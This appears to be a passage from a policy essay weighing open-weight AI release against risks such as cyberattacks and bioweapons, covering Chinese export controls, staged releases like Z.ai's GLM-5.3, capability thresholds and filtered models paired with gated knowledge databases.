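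On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of hosted models. The draft also simplifies licensing for open source exports and exempts technology that is already public, so it might stop very few releases. A writer for Tech Policy Press infers that Beijing didn't consider the risks of the leading Chinese open models unacceptable, since it could have blocked them. Beijing might judge a model that could help start an epidemic differently, since a virus released abroad could reach China. Amodei thinks rival governments are most likely to cooperate on bioterrorism, and a limit on open release could start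 with that risk.

### What openness gives people

The June shutdown is also a good argument for open weights. Anthropic's customers lost two models without warning because of an order from one government. A clinic in Nairobi that ran a downloaded model would have kept working. AISI counts it as a benefit that developers can't change or withdraw an open model once people depend on it, but this also means that developers can't take the model away from a poisoner.

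Releasing a model's weights lets people use it privately. A hospital can analyze patients' records on its own computers without sending anything to the developer, and a dissident can get help without identifying herself to a foreign company. Malicious users get the same privacy, but far more people have honest reasons to want it, so it would be wrong to treat it mainly as cover for crime.

Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims. The July open letter signed by Nvidia and many other companies warns that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights, and the challenge to *Deep Ignorance* was possible because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models. But those models were deliberately weak. Researchers can learn a lot from models that would be of little use to a terrorist, and developers could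 let trusted researchers study the strongest ones privately, as Bengio suggests. Private access would be worse for critics whom the developer doesn't trust.

The argument that releasing weights helps defenders is strongest for people who aren't on a list of approved users. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Z.ai has offered to scan open source projects for flaws with one of its GLM models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such scans could help a volunteer who maintains little-known software more than downloading a model would,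 and a company can offer them without releasing any weights.

### Between full release and none

Axios reports that Z.ai found GLM-5.3 so good at hacking that the company held back the weights for two weeks, while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. After that, anyone could download the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their best models for hacking.

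Two weeks is about a third of the median time to install a patch, and before anyone could install one, the partners had to find the flaws and get someone to repair them. A longer delay would help more. It would be better still if the developer published the weights only after the most serious flaws the model had found were fixed and most users had the update. Meta's practice of publishing an older model while hosting a better one also gives defenders time, but the release doesn't depend on whether they have used that time to make repairs.

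A capability threshold suits the danger of biological weapons better than a delay, because a delayed model would be just as dangerous on release unless defenses had improved in the meantime. The developer tests the model in its most dangerous altered form, as OpenAI did, and keeps it hosted, with the weights private, if it could give a novice serious help. Models below the threshold, which would include most of those that shops and schools need, could be open to everyone. CFG favors such a graded approach and wants developers to invest in safeguards that survive modification, though it admits that these are at an early stage.

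Somebody other than the developer should check the result, since a mistake is permanent. But the White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cybersecurity risks, leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web. If that's right, the framework omits the models that a company can't withdraw after release. The mandatory tests Amodei has called for would cover both open and closed models.

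A developer could also separate a model's knowledge from its other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a filtered hosted model could let trusted users consult a database of the sensitive material, because a filtered model can still use information it is given. The same could work with an open model. Anyone could download the filtered version, and a vaccine laboratory could apply for access to the database. The developer would have to guard the database as carefully as Anthropic guards its weights, because every copy of the model could use it if it leaked.
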